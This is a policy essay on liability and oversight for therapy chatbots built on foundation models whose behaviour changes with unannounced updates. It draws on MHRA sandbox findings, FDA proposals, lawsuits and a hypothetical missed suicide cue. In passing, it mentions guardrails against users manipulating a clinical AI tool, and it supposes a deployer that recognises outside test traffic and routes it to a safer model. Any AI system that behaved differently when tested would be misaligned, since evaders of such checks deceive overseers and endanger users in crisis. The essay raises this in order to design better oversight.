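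In Great Britain, a company can certify a Class I device itself and register it with MHRA. It still needs clinical evidence and has to monitor the product, but no outside body checks its file first. An app that FDA would expect to be tested in a controlled trial could therefore go on sale there on the deployer's own certificate. Many app stores do not separate Great Britain from Northern Ireland, where the EU's MDR applies, so a deployer that sells through one of them has to meet the EU standard as well.

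Limbic, the company with a voice agent in FDA's TEMPO pilot, has an older British product, Limbic Access, with a Class IIa certificate. NHS patients use this chatbot to refer themselves for talking therapy. It collects their details and questionnaire answers, and a machine-learning model predicts which disorder they may have, for a clinician to check. The model selects from a fixed list rather than generating text, and the company can compare its prediction with the clinician's diagnosis. Limbic sells generative support for CBT between sessions as a separate product, Limbic Care.

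British rules therefore require outside review of a predictor whose output clinicians can check, but may not require it for a chatbot that generates therapeutic replies. This makes little sense for suicide risk, because the chatbot's replies reach the patient without a clinician checking them first.

### What MHRA's test programme found

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which companies and the regulator test how existing rules apply to new products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), participants observed that third-party foundation models can alter what a product does in ways that are hard to trace to a particular change. The agency also concluded that the type of technical change does not determine whether the change is significant, so the same prompt edit might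 matter in one product and not in another.

One participant, TORTUS, sells software that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. It found signs of output outside the product's intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. One of its two safeguards, a filter on instructions that users type in, worked well in simulated tests but made no significant difference in practice, because real users rarely tried to manipulate the system. TORTUS tested its own product, which doesn't provide therapy, but the result suggests that deployers who test a chatbot only with simulated users may misjudge how well its safeguards work.

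The MHRA's accompanying *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which is not formal policy, treats unintended outputs, such as unsupported inferences, as safety risks that the manufacturer should control and monitor. Outputs that the manufacturer designed, however, may extend the product's intended purpose and raise its class. On this view, an update that makes the invented app diagnose people would not immediately change its class, but the diagnosing would look designed if the manufacturer left the fault in place.

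MHRA is also preparing a British version of the change control plan and published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 (MHRA, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that, under the draft, an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, would approve the plan. Class I devices could not use these plans, so the invented app could not use one unless it moved up a class. The draft is not known to have become law.

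Closer oversight is likely in the UK. In September, a national commission on AI in healthcare recommended staged rollout, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). On 23 November, MHRA opened a sandbox for AI in mental health, run jointly with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments. MHRA's *AI Airlock* invites developers to apply.

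### Whether the information is enough to judge an update

The AI Act gives a deployer a legal right to information from the model developer. In the UK, a deployer has to rely on its contract and whatever the developer publishes. In the US, confidential files lodged with the FDA have been proposed but not adopted.

A test in the Airlock gives some idea of how useful such information is. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, was developing a tool that summarises hospital notes. Its team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to try out a change control plan. Before running the new model, the team compared the two on features such as training objective, reasoning, use of long inputs and safety training. It made 12 ratings across the tool's two stages. The team expected little change in seven, recommended monitoring in five, and expected a material difference in none.

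The team then ran both versions on synthetic notes, and an AI model graded the summaries. The new summaries were more complete and concise but unexpectedly less readable. The team read examples and found that the newer model tended to pack in more information. A similar change in the invented app could make an exercise harder to follow for someone exhausted and struggling to concentrate. The grader had not been calibrated against clinicians, so the size of the drop in readability is uncertain.

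The comparison was still useful for deciding what to test. The older model refused sensitive requests more often, so the team called for checks on notes that mention self-harm or overdose. A deployer who didn't know about that difference might not think to include such notes. But the only way to find out how the new model handled them was to run it. A therapy chatbot's replies are also harder to test than a summary because there are no source notes to compare them with.

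Documentation that meets only Article 53's minimum would not give the deployer enough information to approve an update. OpenAI's voluntary safety report on GPT-5.6 was more useful, because it showed that replies about self-harm had become worse between June and August. The AI Office can recommend model contract terms for Article 25 agreements. Those terms should require test results for each version and advance notice of changes, so that deployers have time to run their own tests before users receive the new model.

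## Assigning responsibility between model developer and deployer

In the United States, the deployer is responsible to FDA for the finished chatbot, even if it knows little about the underlying model. Hall Render explains that the ideas in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would not change this.

Contracts also tend to shift risk to the deployer. Under OpenAI's 2023 business terms, customers agreed to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about their applications. In return, OpenAI agreed to cover customers only against claims that its service infringed intellectual property. For most other disputes, the terms capped OpenAI's liability at what the customer had paid it in the previous twelve months. If the hypothetical app's deployer spends $7,200 a week on the model, that cap would be about $374,000, a small fraction of what a court might award for a death.

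### Who counts as the developer

According to FDA's minutes of the November 2025 advisory committee meeting, committee member Dr Clarkson asked whether responsibility would lie with developers, with the clinicians who use the tools or with patients. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, replied that developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm, although downstream misuse makes blame harder to assign. He also warned against expecting perfection, and compared chatbots to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers.

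Andrew Trister, chief medical and scientific officer at the health technology company Verily, said that deployers currently tend to carry the liability, because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice system that covers clinicians. He called for actuarial risk modelling, which estimates how often harm will happen and what it will cost, and for indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

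Jacobson and Trister used "developer" differently. Jacobson meant whoever builds the therapy tool, as his own team did. For the invented app, that is the deployer. Trister spoke of a stack of technology, from general models to clinical applications. His developers were technology companies, and his deployers were probably the clinics and health systems that use their products, since those organisations have malpractice cover. On that reading, the company behind the invented app might be a developer. Neither answer establishes what OpenAI is responsible for when its model runs inside another company's app.

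The comments on FDA's discussion paper contain the same ambiguity. The provider groups in Vaidya's report want developers, by which they mean the makers of the finished tools, held accountable instead of doctors. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". A hospital can agree with all of this without taking a view on the foundation model developer that supplies the vendor.

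Trister also suggested borrowing the car industry's six levels of automation, which help establish whether the driver or the car was in control. A similar scale could help divide blame between a clinician and a chatbot, but it would not divide blame between the model developer and the deployer.

### One missed message

Suppose the hypothetical app requests its model by a general name, and the developer switches that name to a new model without warning. A user writes that she has found a home for her cat and feels calmer than she has in months. The crisis detector lets the message through to the model because it contains no obvious sign of risk. The old model would probably have asked whether she was thinking about suicide. The new one congratulates her and suggests a breathing exercise, and she attempts suicide the next day.

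The model developer knew that the model was about to change, and may even have seen worse results on its own self-harm tests, as OpenAI did in August 2026. But it had never tested the new model with this app's 2,000-word prompt. The deployer knew the prompt and knew that its users had low mood, but on the night the user wrote, it didn't know that the model had changed.

Either company could have prevented the bad reply. The deployer could have pinned the model version or added a filter to catch replies that didn't mention help. The model developer could have announced the change and kept the old version running.

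The user or her family would most likely sue the deployer, the company whose name is on the app. They would have to show that a better reply would have changed the outcome, which is difficult. Older case law often treats suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions where the defendant had a special duty of care. Even if the plaintiffs won, they might collect almost nothing from a deployer with no insurance and little money.

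The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Here that principle supports giving some responsibility to both the model developer and the deployer. The developer could warn every customer about a model change with one email, but only the deployer can find out what the new model does in its own app.

### A confidential file at FDA

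FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer or cloud platform would submit information about a model to FDA, which would keep it confidential. A deployer could then refer to the file in its marketing submission if the file's owner agreed. FDA's reviewers would read the file, but the deployer would not need to see it.

Hall Render lists what the file might contain: the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, supported uses, known limitations and failure modes, results on health benchmarks and for different groups of people, safety guardrails, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. Lodging a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It would spare the model developer from answering the same questions for every customer and give the FDA information that a small deployer cannot obtain.

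In the MedTech Dive article, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to FDA's system for drugs, in which a company that makes gel capsules can give FDA its recipe without showing it to the drug makers that buy the capsules. If the owner of a drug master file changes it, FDA's rules require the owner to notify in writing every company authorised to refer to it. For foundation models, however, FDA lists "update notification commitments" only as one thing a voluntary file might include, according to Innolitics.

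The main objection is that model developers have little reason to take part, and FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". A few therapy apps bring in little money for a company with many other customers. A written list of known failures could also help the developer's opponents in a lawsuit. Even the existence of a file can reveal information, and Covington (2025) advised companies considering similar files for AI used in drug development to note what becomes public.

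Voluntary disclosure has also worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how open model developers are, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly rated companies. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but disclosed least about training data and what happened after release, both of which FDA would want to know about.

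Innolitics replies that a file could become a selling point for a model developer that wants health-care customers. FDA could strengthen the incentive by reviewing devices faster when their submissions refer to a complete file. That might work for the few companies seeking authorisation, but deployers of wellness chatbots make no submission, so they would have nothing to attach a file to.

### A legal duty to announce changes

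No federal law requires a model developer to warn deployers before changing a model's behaviour. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. But developers can publish the report on the day of release, and it has to address only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It doesn't have to address failures like a therapy app missing a user's hint. The EU's rules on supplier agreements, which apply from 2028, don't guarantee advance notice either.

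A notice law would have to define which changes require notice. Any change to the parameters, default settings or safety filters behind a model name that customers can request would be a better trigger than a "material" change, because the model developer can't tell what is material to an app it has never seen. The notice should include test results from before and after the change on a few sensitive subjects, including self-harm, so that deployers know what to check first.

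Model developers could fairly object that long notice periods would slow them down, and that some updates make people safer. OpenAI moved the name chat-latest to a new version on 6 August 2026 and again on 7 October. Under a 90-day notice rule, it would have had to announce the October version by 9 July, four weeks before the August version arrived. Nobody could have given useful test results for the October version that early.

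Regulators should require model developers to overlap versions instead of delaying releases. The developer could release a new version at any time, as long as it kept the old one available under its own name for 90 days and told customers how to stay on it. Urgent security and safety fixes could go out immediately, with notice the same day. The overlap would use some of the developer's computing capacity, but the large developers already run several models at once.

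Notice would establish when the deployer knew about the model change, which matters because much of the law on intended use and on therapy claims depends on knowledge. After a notice, the deployer could hardly argue that it was unaware of the change. Notice would not, however, help a deployer that did not read it.

FDA alone may not be able to impose such a notice duty. It can require a device manufacturer to seek notice from suppliers, but a general-purpose model developer isn't a manufacturer in this sense. A notice law that also covered wellness chatbots would almost certainly have to come from Congress or the states.

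### Letting outsiders test

Leo Anthony Celi and his MIT colleague Hilel asked the FDA to require a testing interface through which outsiders could automatically send a chatbot messages that simulate crises. Outsiders would also help design the safety tests. Celi and Hilel wanted this involvement to be compulsory because they considered ordinary monitoring after release inadequate for products that change all the time.

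For the invented app, the interface would have to give researchers access to the whole product, including its prompt and detector, because they would have learned little about the night of the missed message from the bare model alone. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is already considering a more limited version of this idea, in which qualified third parties would run parts of an assessment or judge the results.

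Deployers have a reason to resist outside testing: someone sending thousands of messages could work out the system prompt, which may be the only thing the company has written. A dishonest deployer could also recognise test traffic and route it to a more careful model. Both problems are manageable if approved testers sign confidentiality agreements and run some of their tests through accounts that look like any other user's. The model developer would also have to cooperate, since its abuse monitoring might otherwise block testers who repeatedly pose as suicidal users.

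The more serious limit of outside testing is delay. If an outside group tests the app once a month, an unannounced update will have been live for about 15 days, on average, before the next test. At the rates used earlier, the crisis detector would miss about 13 people at risk in that time. Outside testing is therefore more useful for identifying a company that tests badly than for preventing the first harm.

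### A licence for the chatbot

Some physicians and policy scholars would regulate clinical AI more like a clinician than a device. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensure framework in *JAMA* in 2026. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper cites that framework and a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article by Patel and Blumenthal. Lenz says the model FDA adapted from such thinking consists of training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

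DHInsights explains that a medical school can't test a student on every patient she will ever meet, so examiners test a sample and supervisors watch her practise. A language model also faces more situations than anyone could list. In a proposal to FDA's committee, Patricia Areán, the former National Institute of Mental Health official, suggested a similar approach. Reviewers would assess the development team, read transcripts or simulated sessions, and continue monitoring afterwards. Professional organisations might issue the licences.

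FDA has taken up the idea of examining chatbots but not of licensing them. It would still authorise them as devices, and no board could suspend a chatbot the way a state board suspends a psychologist.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects even to the word "competency". It wants FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, without implying that a system has human-like or general competence. The objection has merit. A person who passes a demanding exam usually has ordinary good sense too, so examiners don't test for it. A model can pass the same exam and still lack the sense to see what the woman meant about her cat.

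Scale is another difference. If a therapist sees 25 clients a week, the invented app's 40,000 weekly users equal the caseloads of 1,600 therapists. A model update can change how the app responds to all of those users overnight, and no board has ever had to deal with the judgement of that many licensed therapists changing at once.

A licensing scheme could address this by attaching the licence to one configuration, meaning a pinned model with a particular prompt, detector and set of filters. The licence would lapse if any of these changed, unless the holder had first passed a new test. This would in effect bar therapy products from using general model names instead of pinned versions. It would also resemble the change control plans that FDA already authorises, so the licence would add most for products outside FDA's reach. A simpler alternative is to keep the licence with a person. Chase Chick,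 chief executive of Gray Sky AI, told the committee that a licensed clinician should stand behind any AI that gives health support, and should be held accountable if the company employs too few clinicians for its number of users.

### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity could reverse the usual contract by requiring the model developer to cover the deployer's losses from any change the developer made without notice. The deployer would cover losses caused by its own prompt. Each company would then bear the risk it controls, without new legislation.

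A small deployer has no leverage to make a model developer cover claims caused by unannounced model changes, but large customers together have obtained similar protection before. In 2023, when businesses worried that AI output might infringe copyright, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend their paying customers against such claims. Hospitals and insurers could press for a similar promise about unannounced changes. Model developers would probably offer it first for pinned versions, where they can control the risk, and exclude general model names that don't specify a version.

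Insurance is closer to what Trister had in mind. An insurer has to estimate how often the app will fail and how much each failure will cost. Suppose the model mishandles one of the six people the detector misses each week, one in 500 of those failures leads to a successful claim, and each claim costs $5 million. The expected cost is then about $520,000 a year, or $13 for each weekly user. If an update makes the model mishandle three of the six, the cost rises to about $1.56 million. These numbers are all invented, but they show how an update can change the expected cost after the insurer has set a price based on the old model.

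In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer should check whether its policy contains one.

Insurers that offer cover could require safeguards that regulators have not, such as pinned model versions, a reply filter and a regression test before every switch. They could also charge more to companies that use a general model name. They would then have a financial reason to check what deployers do. But insurance doesn't help an injured user if the deployer never bought it, so a state that wanted it to protect the public would have to make it compulsory, as most states do for cars.

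### Upstream suppliers in court

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, in many cases even if they took reasonable care. The maker of a component can also be liable. Under the usual American rule, the claimant must show either that the component was defective, or that its maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and that the combination was defective. For example, a company that only supplied sound screws for a ladder isn't liable if the ladder was badly designed.

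The best-known attempt to apply this rule to an AI supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations on Character.AI. The families' lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working on Google's LaMDA model (Fortune, 2026). In 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Google replied that it never "had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's model (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

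In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claim against Google as a component maker. She accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces this reasoning to the social media addiction cases, in which claimants attacked features such as endless feeds and missing age checks rather than other users' posts. Garcia (2025) made similar complaints about design to the Senate that September, describing a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". By the same logic, a claimant against the invented app could attack the missing reply filter or the decision to use a general model name.

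On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle before any jury heard the case, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Neither side is known to have reopened it. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports five settled cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, all on confidential terms.

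The ruling on Google is a weak precedent because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and other courts don't have to follow a district judge. The facts were also unusual. Garcia alleged close ties between Google and Character.AI, whereas OpenAI sells the same model to thousands of customers and plays no part in how the hypothetical app uses it. The claimant in the case of the missed message would probably have to prove that the updated model was itself defective. Test results showing that the developer knew its model had become worse at handling self-harm would help her prove this.

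The suits against OpenAI don't settle the question either. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco over his conversations with ChatGPT, and seven more suits followed in November. Fortune reported in January that such cases were continuing, and no verdict is known as of December 2026. OpenAI both develops the model and offers ChatGPT to the public, so a court can hold it liable without dividing responsibility between developer and deployer. The Raines' amended complaint does make one allegation relevant to updates, that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam's death. If a court accepts that loosening a model's safeguards can be a design defect, injured users of a deployer's chatbot could make the same argument against the model's developer.

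Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the model developer and the deployer, but each can still argue that someone else was at fault, including the other.

### Bills that would share liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products. Injured people and federal and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product or unreasonable danger. A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to limit liability unreasonably.

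The bill does not clearly assign responsibility for a chatbot built only from a prompt. OpenAI expects its customers to write system prompts, so a prompt may not count as a substantial modification. In that case, the model developer would bear most of the risk. But the deployer designed the finished app, which is also an AI system, so a court could treat the deployer as a developer too. Congress could avoid years of argument by stating which company is responsible for the prompt and which for the model.

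Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, takes the opposite approach. It would protect AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their products for clients, if the developer publishes documentation and updates it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new way the product can fail. The invented app would not qualify because no professional is involved. A supervised service could qualify, but 30 days after a release is a long wait for a user in crisis. Neither bill is known to have become law.

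Model developers' main argument against shared liability is that they cannot foresee what thousands of customers will build. They might forbid mental health uses to avoid open-ended risk, which would push deployers towards weaker models or towards hosts that don't check how their models are used. The component rule partly addresses this concern because a supplier whose component was sound is not liable. A statute could go further and limit the developer's share of liability to harm from changes it had not announced.

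The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. The first cases about a hosted model are probably years away.

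### The missed message under each proposal

| Proposal | Who would have known about the change | Would it have prevented the reply? | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master file | FDA, if the developer updated the file and a reviewer had reason to open it | Probably not | The deployer |
| Notice duty | Both companies, in advance | Yes, if the deployer stayed on the old version until it had tested the new one | The deployer if it ignored a notice; the developer if it sent none and the law allowed a claim |
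| Outside testing | Researchers, probably weeks later | Not for her, but perhaps for later users | The deployer |
| Licence for one configuration | The deployer, which would have to pin the model | Yes, if the pin held | The licence holder, or its insurer if the licence required cover |
| Indemnity and insurance | The insurer, if the policy required reports of changes | Only through conditions such as pinning | The insurer, or the developer up to the amount it had promised |
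| Shared product liability | Nobody new | Only by making both companies more careful | Both, in shares set by a jury or a statute |

A notice duty is the only proposal that would have given the deployer the missing fact before the woman wrote her message. Model developers would need to be liable for breaching it, because otherwise they lose little by forgetting to send the email.

The fairest division of liability depends on which model name the deployer requested. The invented app used a general name, which OpenAI advises against for finished products, so the deployer accepted the risk of sudden changes and should bear most of the loss. If the deployer had requested a pinned version and the developer had changed the model behind that name, the developer should bear most of the loss.

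Even if a court divided liability fairly, a contract could shift the developer's share to the deployer. If a jury awarded $5 million and assigned a fifth of it to the model developer, terms like OpenAI's from 2023 would let the developer ask the deployer to repay that $1 million, because the claim concerned the deployer's application. A law that shared liability would therefore have to stop the developer from passing its share to the deployer. It should also require the deployer to carry insurance, since a small company that owed the other $4 million would probably close before it paid.
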